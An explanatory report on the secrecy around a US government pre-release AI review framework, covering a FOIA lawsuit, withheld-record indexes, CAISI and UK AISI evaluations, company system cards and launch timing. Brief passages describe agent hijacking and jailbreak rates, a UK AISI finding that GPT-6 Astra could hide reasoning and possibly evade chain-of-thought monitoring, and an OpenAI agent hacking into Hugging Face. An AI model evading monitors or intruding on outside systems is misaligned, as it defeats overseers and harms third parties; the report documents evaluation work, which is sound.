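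The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the White House Office, which includes the chief of staff, the White House Counsel and the President's closest advisers. Under a 1996 court ruling, it doesn't cover the National Security Council either. The public can start requesting their records five years after a president leaves office, which for this administration would normally mean January 2034.

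Outsiders therefore have a much better chance of getting a memo that an adviser emailed to OSTP than one the adviser kept within the White House Office. OSTP's copy is an agency record, though officials may still claim it is privileged. The NSA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, are also agencies. AI companies are not, so someone who wants a company's account of a review has to ask the agencies for the messages they exchanged with it.

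### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August, four days after the White House announced that the framework was complete, Protect Democracy sent the same records request to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asks for the full text of the framework, the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It also asks for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government launched in July.

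*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by one of the group's lawyers, describes the first replies, which were unhelpful. ONCD wrote on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. OSTP said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked her to paste the text into an email. The other two had not acknowledged the request by 1 September.

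ONCD's excuse can be partly checked. In December 2025, it assigned the number 26-F-103 to an unrelated request from the conservative legal group America First Legal (2026). Eight months later, it assigned 26-F-142 to Protect Democracy's request. If ONCD numbers its requests in order, it received only about 39 in that time, or roughly five a month. The office also had a full-time contract specialist for FOIA work, according to ONCD (2026). A backlog therefore looks like a weak explanation, although one difficult request can occupy a small office for weeks. But ONCD also refused to expedite America First Legal's request and sent nothing further before that group sued, so its slowness is not evidence that it was stalling about AI in particular.

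Protect Democracy sued the four offices in a federal court in Washington on 1 September. It asked the judge to order them to complete an adequate search by 15 September and hand over the records and an index by the end of the month. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that speed matters because each new model goes through the review, so information about the rules could be out of date within weeks. The group wrote that it was asking only for the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmark or thresholds. To show that the framework was unclassified, it cited the order's text and the White House official's August remark about not broadcasting unclassified things.

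Outsiders should read a complaint as one side's case. Lawyers use the phrase "on information and belief" for things their client believes but may not yet be able to prove. Protect Democracy uses it, for example, to allege that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government in June to limit who got its newest models. The allegation adds little to what OpenAI had already said publicly about the government's request.

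OSTP sent 132 pages within two weeks. The AI critic Gary Marcus got a copy from the group and posted images of the first 20 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes those pages as mostly grey blocks, disclosing little beyond the involvement of Kratsios, who directs OSTP, and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked which companies were taking part in the framework, so outsiders cannot infer anything from the lack of such a list in the government's later reply.

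ONCD replied for all four offices on Friday 30 October. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter and index, which Protect Democracy posted online. Reed (2026), in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, gives the same totals. The Information's reporters also had the letter, and their article, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, describes the refusal as coming despite a September agreement. Such agreements normally commit an agency to dates but leave it free to claim exemptions, so ONCD did not necessarily violate the agreement. All three accounts rely on the same letter, so they can't confirm that ONCD's reasons are true.

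### What the index reveals

| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The first row helps show how detailed the framework is. Seven pages can hold deadlines, contacts and rules on secure handling, but not a full testing procedure. If officials have written one, it is probably in the classified benchmark or some other document. The date also supports the White House's claim that it met the 1 August deadline. It is better evidence than the unnamed official's remark because ONCD gave the date to an opponent in a lawsuit.

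The index lists no later version of the framework, although the search found other records from as late as 17 September. This is modest evidence that officials did not revise the text in the six weeks after they briefed companies. The evidence would be stronger if Protect Democracy had asked for every version, but its request described the text completed by 1 August, so staff may have looked only for that one.

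The messages about trusted partners reveal the most about how the programme works. The earliest are from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the written rules. Around the same time, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group and Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, so the first messages probably concern one or both models. One of the 28 records is a letter from Commerce. It may concern Mythos 5, which Commerce had restricted, but this is a guess because the description doesn't include a model's name.

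ONCD justified its secrecy by telling Protect Democracy that the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to it for national security purposes. Apparently, an organisation got onto the partner list by being a customer of an AI lab, which would help explain why outsiders could find no application process. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The index doesn't show how officials chose from the customer lists, or whether they rejected anyone.

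Outsiders also cannot work out the number of partners from the number of messages, because one email could name fifty organisations, or several could concern the same bank. The 46 pages are consistent with De Mooy's August estimate of roughly 100 organisations, but also with 20 or 1,000. Approvals may have continued long after 17 September, the last date in the records, since an agency normally stops collecting records on the day its search begins.

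The government cited the draft executive order as its record on legal authority. ONCD said the draft includes a discussion of authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that checks whether presidential orders are lawful. The draft is dated three days after Trump called off the signing, so officials kept working on the order almost without a break. If this is the only relevant record, the four offices may have no separate legal memo on the framework, which would be consistent with the order naming no statute. The Office of Legal Counsel could still have one, but Protect Democracy did not sue the Justice Department.

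No record in the index matches the request for GOLD EAGLE's terms. The programme may have no written terms, another agency may hold them, or the search may have missed them. The lack of a match alone does not strongly favour any of these explanations. Protect Democracy could challenge the search in court.

### Reading the exemption numbers

Exemption 1, which covers classified information, is the most surprising claim about the framework, because the White House official had implied in August that the text was unclassified. That official may have been imprecise. The seven pages might also contain a few classified passages that officials left out when they briefed companies, though that would be hard to reconcile with ONCD's claim that it could not separate out anything for release. Or someone may have classified the text later. Under the classification order that President Obama signed in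 2009, officials could classify a document after receiving a FOIA request for it, but only with a senior official's involvement.

ONCD wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The usual standard is "serious damage" for secret information and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret information, and ONCD's phrase matches neither. The phrase is weak evidence of the framework's classification level, because a lawyer may have just left out a word.

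ONCD based its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects warnings about cyber threats and details of defences that companies share with the government. That law fits poorly with a policy that the government wrote, unless the policy repeats what companies had told officials. ONCD did not cite the NSA's secrecy statute, which is slight evidence that the seven pages contain little about the NSA's methods, though the lawyers may have thought they didn't need it.

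OSTP's 132 pages support fewer conclusions. Kratsios and Klein both appear in the file, which shows that the office's senior staff took part but not what either of them wanted. The narrower request is enough to explain why the October total was smaller than OSTP's September release.

Where an agency leaves senders, recipients and dates visible, outsiders can put the messages in order and see which offices joined a discussion just before a decision. They can also compare copies from different agencies, because one may leave a line visible that another has covered. The size of a covered space can also help identify a missing word. In 2004 the cryptographers David Naccache and Claire Whelan measured one covered word in an intelligence briefing about Osama bin Laden and concluded that it was probably "Egyptian". They could do this because the gap was short, the font was known and the sentence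 allowed few possible words, so the method can't recover a fully covered page.

### Could a finished framework still be a draft?

Exemption 5 is hard to reconcile with what officials had announced, because the White House had already called the framework complete and shown it to companies. The exemption is best known for protecting the drafts and advice that come before a decision. OSTP (2021) defended such secrecy in a letter, arguing that release would "chill internal debate" among federal employees. But in 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that Exemption 5 does not protect the policies an agency has actually adopted. In 2001 it refused to treat messages between the Interior Department and Native American tribes as internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. AI companies also have their own interests, and ONCD did not claim Exemption 5 for its messages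 to them.

The government could answer that officials were still deliberating. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Forlini described the text as a draft, though Axios described it as complete. The government could also cite a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that a document can remain a draft even if no later version follows, so long as the agency never treated it as settled. That argument is weaker if officials have been applying the framework to models. A framework can be in force while officials consider extending it, just as a law remains in force while legislators discuss amending it.

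A better answer may be that the number 5 refers to a privilege other than deliberation. ONCD's letter invoked three privileges under Exemption 5: deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications. The presidential communications privilege can protect finished documents as well as drafts. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim for an unclassified presidential directive on development aid, because the government had circulated it well beyond the President's close advisers. The framework had gone even further, to people outside the government, although officials did not let them copy the final version.

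A claim of Exemption 5, which covers the deliberation privilege, is poor evidence that the framework is unfinished. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that frequent requesters call it the "withhold it because you want to" exemption. Lawyers also tend to claim every exemption that might apply, in case a judge rejects one. Suppose, with invented figures, that they would claim Exemption 5 for 95% of real drafts and for 70% of finished policies that officials wanted to keep secret. The claim would then be only about 1.4 times as likely for a draft as for one of those finished policies.

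Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it had reviewed by 6 November. If the dispute goes to a judge, ONCD will probably have to submit a sworn statement explaining why the framework is classified, and the judge may want to know who classified it and when. If the judge rejected Exemption 5 but accepted Exemption 1, the text would stay secret, though outsiders would have good reason to treat it as settled policy. If the judge decided that ONCD could separate the unclassified parts, the public could compare them with the leaked descriptions line by line.

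## What do the testing agencies and the tested companies disclose?

Agencies and developers publish some evidence about government testing themselves, so outsiders can get it without a lawsuit. Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published at least six evaluations of Chinese models, one of them jointly with UK AISI, its British counterpart. Developers also describe outside tests of their models in system cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that accompany a new model.

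### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI began in September 2025 by comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. The security tests included agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as an email, to make the model work for the attacker. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American ones to follow such instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

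The table summarises four of the evaluations.

| Published | Chinese models | American models compared | What CAISI measured | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Ability, cost, security, censorship, downloads | The best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Ability, censorship, downloads | Kimi solved 40% of one set of hacking tasks and GPT-5 solved 73.5% |
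| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Ability, cost | V4 was about eight months behind the best US models |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Ability, hijacking, safeguards | GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |

CAISI combines the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

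The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at eight months, using nine benchmarks, two of which had private questions. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

The political officials who oversee the agency were less restrained. When the first evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's results support his claim on hacking, but on a broad test of knowledge DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese models, such as its finding that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Outsiders can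 therefore trust the tables more than the press releases.

The reports also show that Representative Khanna was right that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. Both 2025 evaluations had such findings. In December, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. The May 2026 evaluation of V4 and the July evaluation of GLM-5.2 have no censorship test. The findings were already missing a month before the reported June instruction to pause publication, so that instruction can't be the original cause. CAISI may just have wanted a shorter report in May, since it also left out hijacking and jailbreaks. That explanation fits July less well, because the July report covers those two subjects again but still omits censorship.

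### American scores in a report on a Chinese model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) assesses a Chinese model, but its appendix also gives scores for three American ones. One is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. CAISI tested all three with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are separate filters that block dangerous requests, and the public versions have them on, so the companies must have arranged special access. CAISI reached the models through commercial cloud services, which suggests it did not need its own copies.

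| Hacking test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| CTF-Archive: breaking into practice programs to find a hidden code | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview led clearly on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 led on CTF-Archive by a margin small enough to be chance. If the government had set its threshold at 50% on ExploitBench, only Mythos Preview would have been covered. At 50% on CTF-Archive, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have been covered, and Opus 4.8 would have fallen short by less than two points. So an outsider who knew the threshold would also need to know the test to tell which models were covered.

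Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause reports on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI published these American scores five weeks after that instruction. Either the instruction allowed comparisons inside a report on a foreign model, or officials applied it loosely.

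The report's cover is dated 8 July, but CAISI (2026) released it on 17 July, and the text includes a share-price figure from that day, so somebody edited it after the cover date. The edit could have been part of a political review or an ordinary last check. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release. The gap was 31 days for GLM-5.2 and 34 days for GLM-5.3. If officials added a new stage of approval after June, it did not noticeably slow publication.

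### Why the NSA's tests may be different

CAISI's reports show what one US agency could measure in 2026, but the executive order gives the NSA the power to make determinations under the classified benchmark, and the NSA may be testing for different things. CAISI's tests include ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites, and CTF-Archive, which uses 285 problems from a training platform at Arizona State University. An intelligence agency would also want to know whether a model can break into foreign military networks or find the flaws that its own hackers rely on.

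Public tests also become less informative when models reach the top score or remember the answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra, which was released on 3 September, scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest effort tested. OpenAI suspected that the score was partly due to memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and used that instead. OpenAI also combined five attempts at each flaw and gave full marks if any of them took control of the program, while CAISI reported the share of steps completed, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

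If the newest model gets everything right on a test, the test can't show how far that model is above a threshold. The NSA therefore probably uses harder or newer tasks, perhaps including flaws that nobody outside the agency knows about. It would also have trouble using CAISI's arrangement with commercial cloud services, because every question would pass through a company's computers. The NSA could avoid this by running the model on a secure government system. That would fit the leaked accounts of secure storage and access logs, although those precautions also protect the developer.

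CAISI has publicly confirmed testing American models before their release. In late 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with its British counterpart and published the results. NIST still lists them, but no later entry on its list is recognisably a report on an American company's unreleased model. Outsiders have a growing record of how CAISI tests Chinese models that anyone can download, but much less information about how it tests the models the order is about.

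### What a small budget can and cannot show

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the agency, now called CAISSI, has a budget of only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned, so the head of its parent institute is filling in.

A budget can give a rough upper limit on the number of thorough tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads and that CAISSI spends everything on staff. It could then employ 40 people. If half of them tested models, and each test took five people two months, they could complete 24 tests a year. If each test took ten people three months, they could complete eight. A claim that CAISSI thoroughly tests hundreds of models a year would therefore be doubtful, but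 a claim of a dozen would be plausible.

Other agencies could lend staff, and companies could supply computing power. AI agents can also do some of the testing, which makes the assumption about staff time less reliable every few months. CAISI's budget does not limit the NSA, which has its own classified budget and could test many models without any trace in the Commerce Department's accounts.

Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Reuters had reported in October that officials from the agency would move to the White House, which gives the AP's account some support, though both stories could come from the same sources. The AP's sources described ongoing conversations, so the arrangement may have changed since.

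Critics quoted in the story worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the agency influence and money. The story gives no example of an altered finding. Still, if White House staff can see CAISSI's future reports before their release, a report that suits the administration is weaker evidence than it would have been when CAISSI worked only for the Commerce Department.

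The AP also reported that the agency had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. Besides its evaluations of Chinese models, the agency has released, under its new name, guidance on responding to incidents and a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. The AP's claim may be accurate for reports on American models.

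### What the British tester publishes

UK AISI tests models from the same American companies, sometimes before release, and publishes some of the results. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. The news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. The earlier version and GPT-5.5 had each completed it in three of ten. The newer version also took over a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

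Because UK AISI gave the number of attempts, outsiders can check how much the improvement means. If the two versions of Mythos were equally capable and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time by chance. The jump from three to six is therefore weak evidence of progress, though the success on the second network makes it more convincing. The results also show that the British testers tested at least two versions of the same model.

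A government tester can measure how often a model takes over a simulated network, compare the model with an earlier version or a rival, and publish the results without giving readers a working attack. The NSA has more secret knowledge of hacking than UK AISI, so it can probably learn at least as much. UK AISI's results don't show what the NSA concluded about the same models, because the NSA may use different tasks and a different threshold.

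OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also includes work by UK AISI on whether people can supervise the model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition maths problems that take a person 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate only on problems that take a person less than four minutes. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should look like 93% of the time, up from 48%. UK AISI concluded that these abilities could help the model evade monitoring.

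The card also records that UK AISI had little time, could not complete its tests of Astra acting as an agent, and made "no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". That disclaimer makes it harder for OpenAI to present the test as an endorsement. The shortage of time is also a small clue about procedure, because even an agency with eight times CAISI's budget could not finish everything before the card came out.

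### What the companies say about government testing

A useful disclosure about a government test includes the agency, the model version, how long the test took, what the testers found and what the developer changed. Companies have sometimes disclosed most of these details. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, and that it had restructured its safeguards in response.

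Those accounts show that CAISI's testing could lead a company to change its product's safeguards before the order existed. The reviews were voluntary, and no threat was needed because both companies wanted to fix the flaws. Neither account shows what would have happened if a company had refused.

OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra reveal much less about the US government. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, explains that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. After one of its agents hacked into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and it restarted one large training run only on 28 August. Neither *Path to Astra* nor *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the launch, mentions a government review.

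The system card names several outside testers, but only Irregular, a private security company, is listed in the section on hacking ability, where a test by the NSA or CAISSI would naturally appear. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. Another section covers jailbreak testing by four "private" organisations. The word "private" might imply that public bodies did similar work that OpenAI left out, but it could equally be a plain description.

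The US nevertheless very likely reviewed Astra, since Astra seems to fit every part of the leaked definition of a covered model. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step.

Suppose an outsider, before reading OpenAI's documents, was 90% sure that the government had reviewed the model. If OpenAI would omit such a review 60% of the time (an invented figure), its silence would lower that probability only to about 84%. The silence is better evidence about OpenAI's disclosure habits than about what the government did. If OpenAI doesn't mention a review even for a model this capable, outsiders can infer very little when it doesn't mention one for a less capable model.

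One source, the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), reported that the full version of Astra would go first to a small group of testers that included the US government. OpenAI mentions a small group of early testers in its own post but doesn't name them. Even if the blog is right, an agency with early access to a model is not necessarily reviewing it. The NSA, for example, might want to use Astra to find flaws in government systems.

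Anthropic's clearest mention of US government testing after June concerns another company's model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. It also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic had a commercial reason to cite CAISI on a rival's model. CAISI's finding is a useful check on GLM-5.3's abilities, but it doesn't verify Anthropic's comparison of safeguards.

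Google has given the least detail. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named UK AISI among the bodies that had received early access but gave no results. The announcement named no US agency, which is unsurprising because Google DeepMind did not sign its testing agreement with CAISI until May 2026.

| Company and date | Government body mentioned | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|
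| OpenAI, September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | The product, the flaws and how quickly it fixed them |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | A broad jailbreak and a change to its safeguards |
| Google, November 2025 | UK AISI | Early access to Gemini 3 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | "The government" | A request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | UK AISI | Numbers and limits from tests of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning |
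| Anthropic, September 2026 | CAISI | A finding about a Chinese competitor's model |

Company statements about the US government changed over this period. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic named an agency and described technical findings. In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed a government request but no findings, and in September it attributed Astra's delay entirely to its own safety work. One possible reason for the change is the executive order, which makes early access subject to nondisclosure requirements. Another is that nobody in government asked OpenAI to delay Astra. A third is that OpenAI preferred to take the credit for being careful. The evidence comes mostly from one company, so it is too limited to choose between these explanations.

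Developers can also edit their documents after publication. OpenAI's card for Astra has a change log with six entries from September, which cover corrected health scores, revised alignment sections and added products. None concerns a government test. An outsider who saves each version of a card can check whether the log is complete. If a sentence about an agency had been deleted, that would be more informative than if the card had never mentioned the agency.

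### Who benefits from a mention?

A company that mentions government testing can make customers think officials have approved its model, even if the testers only looked at one narrow question. A company that writes "tested by" is claiming that the agency had access to its model, not reporting what the agency found. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. It may believe that better testing makes AI safer, but it would also benefit commercially from being able to cite a respected agency.

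Unflattering details are more convincing. OpenAI gained little by publishing UK AISI's conclusion that Astra might be able to evade monitoring, or Irregular's higher count of successful attacks. But a company still decides which tests to describe, and it can include one embarrassing result while omitting a worse one. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards summarizes an internal report that contains details the company considers unsuitable for publication. Government reviewers may have seen the internal report.

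California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report publicly how much third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model for catastrophic risk. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that risk. A developer could argue that a federal agency doing its own review is not a third-party evaluator. The law also lets developers redact information to protect national security, but they generally must describe what kind of information they cut and why. A redaction notice in a future report could therefore be a clue that a review took place.

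### How to read a securities filing

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, as Fortune reported. On the points it covers, such a filing deserves more trust than a launch post, because investors can sue over false statements in it. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The company is also liable if it leaves out an important fact that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled.

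But the law does not require a company to list every government review. A fact is "material" enough to disclose if a reasonable investor would probably consider it significant. For a company of Anthropic's size, an order to withdraw its best model would probably qualify, but private advice to change one safeguard rarely would. If a filing mentions no withdrawals beyond those already public, that is fairly good evidence that no others had happened by then, but almost no evidence about private advice.

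The tense of a warning can also matter. Companies fill these filings with risks that "may" or "could" occur, and lawyers include many of them as a precaution, so a warning that the government could delay a future model is weak evidence that it has done so. But in 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over a warning that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had allegedly already happened. Anthropic would have taken a similar legal risk if it had warned only that officials might someday restrict its models, since the Commerce Department had already restricted them in June. Outsiders can learn much more from a statement that the government has restricted a model than from many warnings that it might.

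The absence of the classified benchmark from these filings is the least informative omission, because a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, prohibits companies from including classified information in them. If the NSA had told Anthropic its score, and the score was classified, Anthropic could not have disclosed it there, however important it was to investors.

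## Can the outcomes of reviews be read from how models are released?

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, who can use it and what it refuses to do, even if the company's filings and system cards don't mention a government review. If reviews delay, restrict or alter models, some of those effects should be visible. But companies also delay and restrict models for their own reasons. In the two clearest cases of 2026, Anthropic's suspended models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, outsiders learned of the government's role from company statements and a leaked letter, and could not have worked it out from the dates.

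### Other reasons to hold back a model

Developers limited access to their best hacking models before the executive order existed. Çelebi (2026) reports that at the end of April, OpenAI was about to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber only to "critical cyber defenders", and Anthropic had already judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release. OpenAI's chief executive mentioned working with the government on access, so officials may have had some influence even then. But no framework required the limits, and both companies had their own reasons to be careful.

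A limited launch is therefore weak evidence of a review. Suppose, for illustration, that developers would limit 50% of such launches without a review, and that 80% are limited when officials review the model. A limited launch is then only 1.6 times as likely with a review as without one.

| Possible cause | What outsiders would see | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Government review | A late or limited launch of a model that is good at hacking | A dated official letter, or a list of users that officials approved |
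| The developer's own safety work | Much the same | A delay that began before officials had the model, or a published account of the flaw and its repair |
| Computing shortage | Waiting lists and usage caps | Caps on harmless models too, which ease as new data centres open |
| Competition | A hurried launch, or several close together | Launches within days of a rival's |
| Marketing and pricing | Access only for chosen customers or expensive plans | Anyone willing to pay can get in |

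The limited launch of GPT-5.6 had more than one of these causes. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists both the government's request and the company's own uncertainty about how people might use the model among the reasons for "a phased release". OpenAI might have limited the launch without the request, though perhaps less tightly. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the launch included only about 20 partners and that the government approved each one by name. A company acting alone would not have needed that approval.

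Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro shows how hard it is to interpret a delay. Chief executive Sundar Pichai had said the model would arrive in June. Fortune (2026) reported that it was still unreleased on 3 September, although Google had released four of its cheaper Flash models in 106 days. A review that held up only the strongest models would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of computing power, because small models need less of it. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, blamed staff departures and poor allocation of computing power, which the Gemini team was competing for with Google's cloud business. It put the odds of Google catching up with the best models at zero. On 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a widely watched index. Specialists had badly misjudged Google's prospects, so outsiders should be cautious about attributing a company's delays to a secret review.

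### Four Google models in seven weeks

Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to its announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It was the fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks, according to a Chinese news report, *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了* (杨, 2026). The executive order gives the government access to each model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Four full reviews in sequence would take 120 days, but the four launches came within 49. So if the government reviewed these models, the reviews overlapped, took less than 30 days, began well before the first launch, or did not cover every model.

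Overlapping reviews would fit the dates. Google announced Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). If each review lasted 30 days and ended on launch day, Carbon's began on 28 September and Neon's on 19 October. Testers would have had both models for nine days, which an agency with two teams could manage.

Shorter reviews would also fit, because the order sets a maximum length but no minimum. Four consecutive 12-day reviews, for example, would take 48 days.

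Even full-length reviews run strictly one after another are possible if the first started early enough. If it began on 21 July, the four reviews would have ended on 20 August, 19 September, 19 October and 18 November. Google would have had to hold the first model until about the end of September, but each launch would still have come on or after the day its review ended. The first model could have been ready for testing in July, since Google was already promoting the series that month, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*.

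Officials may also have skipped a model. In a comparison chart reproduced by Willison, Google recommends Gemini 4 Hydrogen for fast everyday work and offers it to everyone. Hydrogen scores 54 on a general index of ability, against 60 for Carbon and 61 for Neon. A reviewer with limited time might reasonably skip it, though a general index is a poor guide to a model's score on a secret hacking test.

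All four explanations predict these dates about equally well, so the dates give little reason to prefer one over another. Because the scheme is voluntary, the dates are also consistent with Google having submitted nothing. They rule out only one arrangement, in which officials reviewed the models one at a time, took the full 30 days for each, and Google launched each model as soon as its review ended. The first and last launches would then have been 90 days apart. To choose among the remaining possibilities, an outsider would need to know when Google gave officials each model, which a single email could show.

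Google first gave Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the company's plan to widen access after collecting feedback and improving the model's guardrails. This staged release could be the trusted-partner stage of the government's framework or a cautious company's ordinary practice. The records the government withheld from Protect Democracy include messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, but the last is dated 17 September. A similar message to Google from late October would connect Carbon's launch to the framework far more firmly than its date does.

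### How many launches would a comparison need?

An outsider could also compare launches before and after August 2026, when officials completed the framework. The table lists twelve prominent launches by US companies.

| Date in 2026 | Model | First users | Stated reason for any limit or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Anthropic thought it too dangerous for the public |
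| About 1 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Cyber defenders | Trusted access for security work |
| Late May | Claude Opus 4.8 | The public | None |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, until 12 June | None at launch |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners | Fewer safeguards than Fable 5 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners | Government request and OpenAI's own caution |
| **August** | **Framework completed** | | |
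| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Possibly a small group before the public | OpenAI's safety work |
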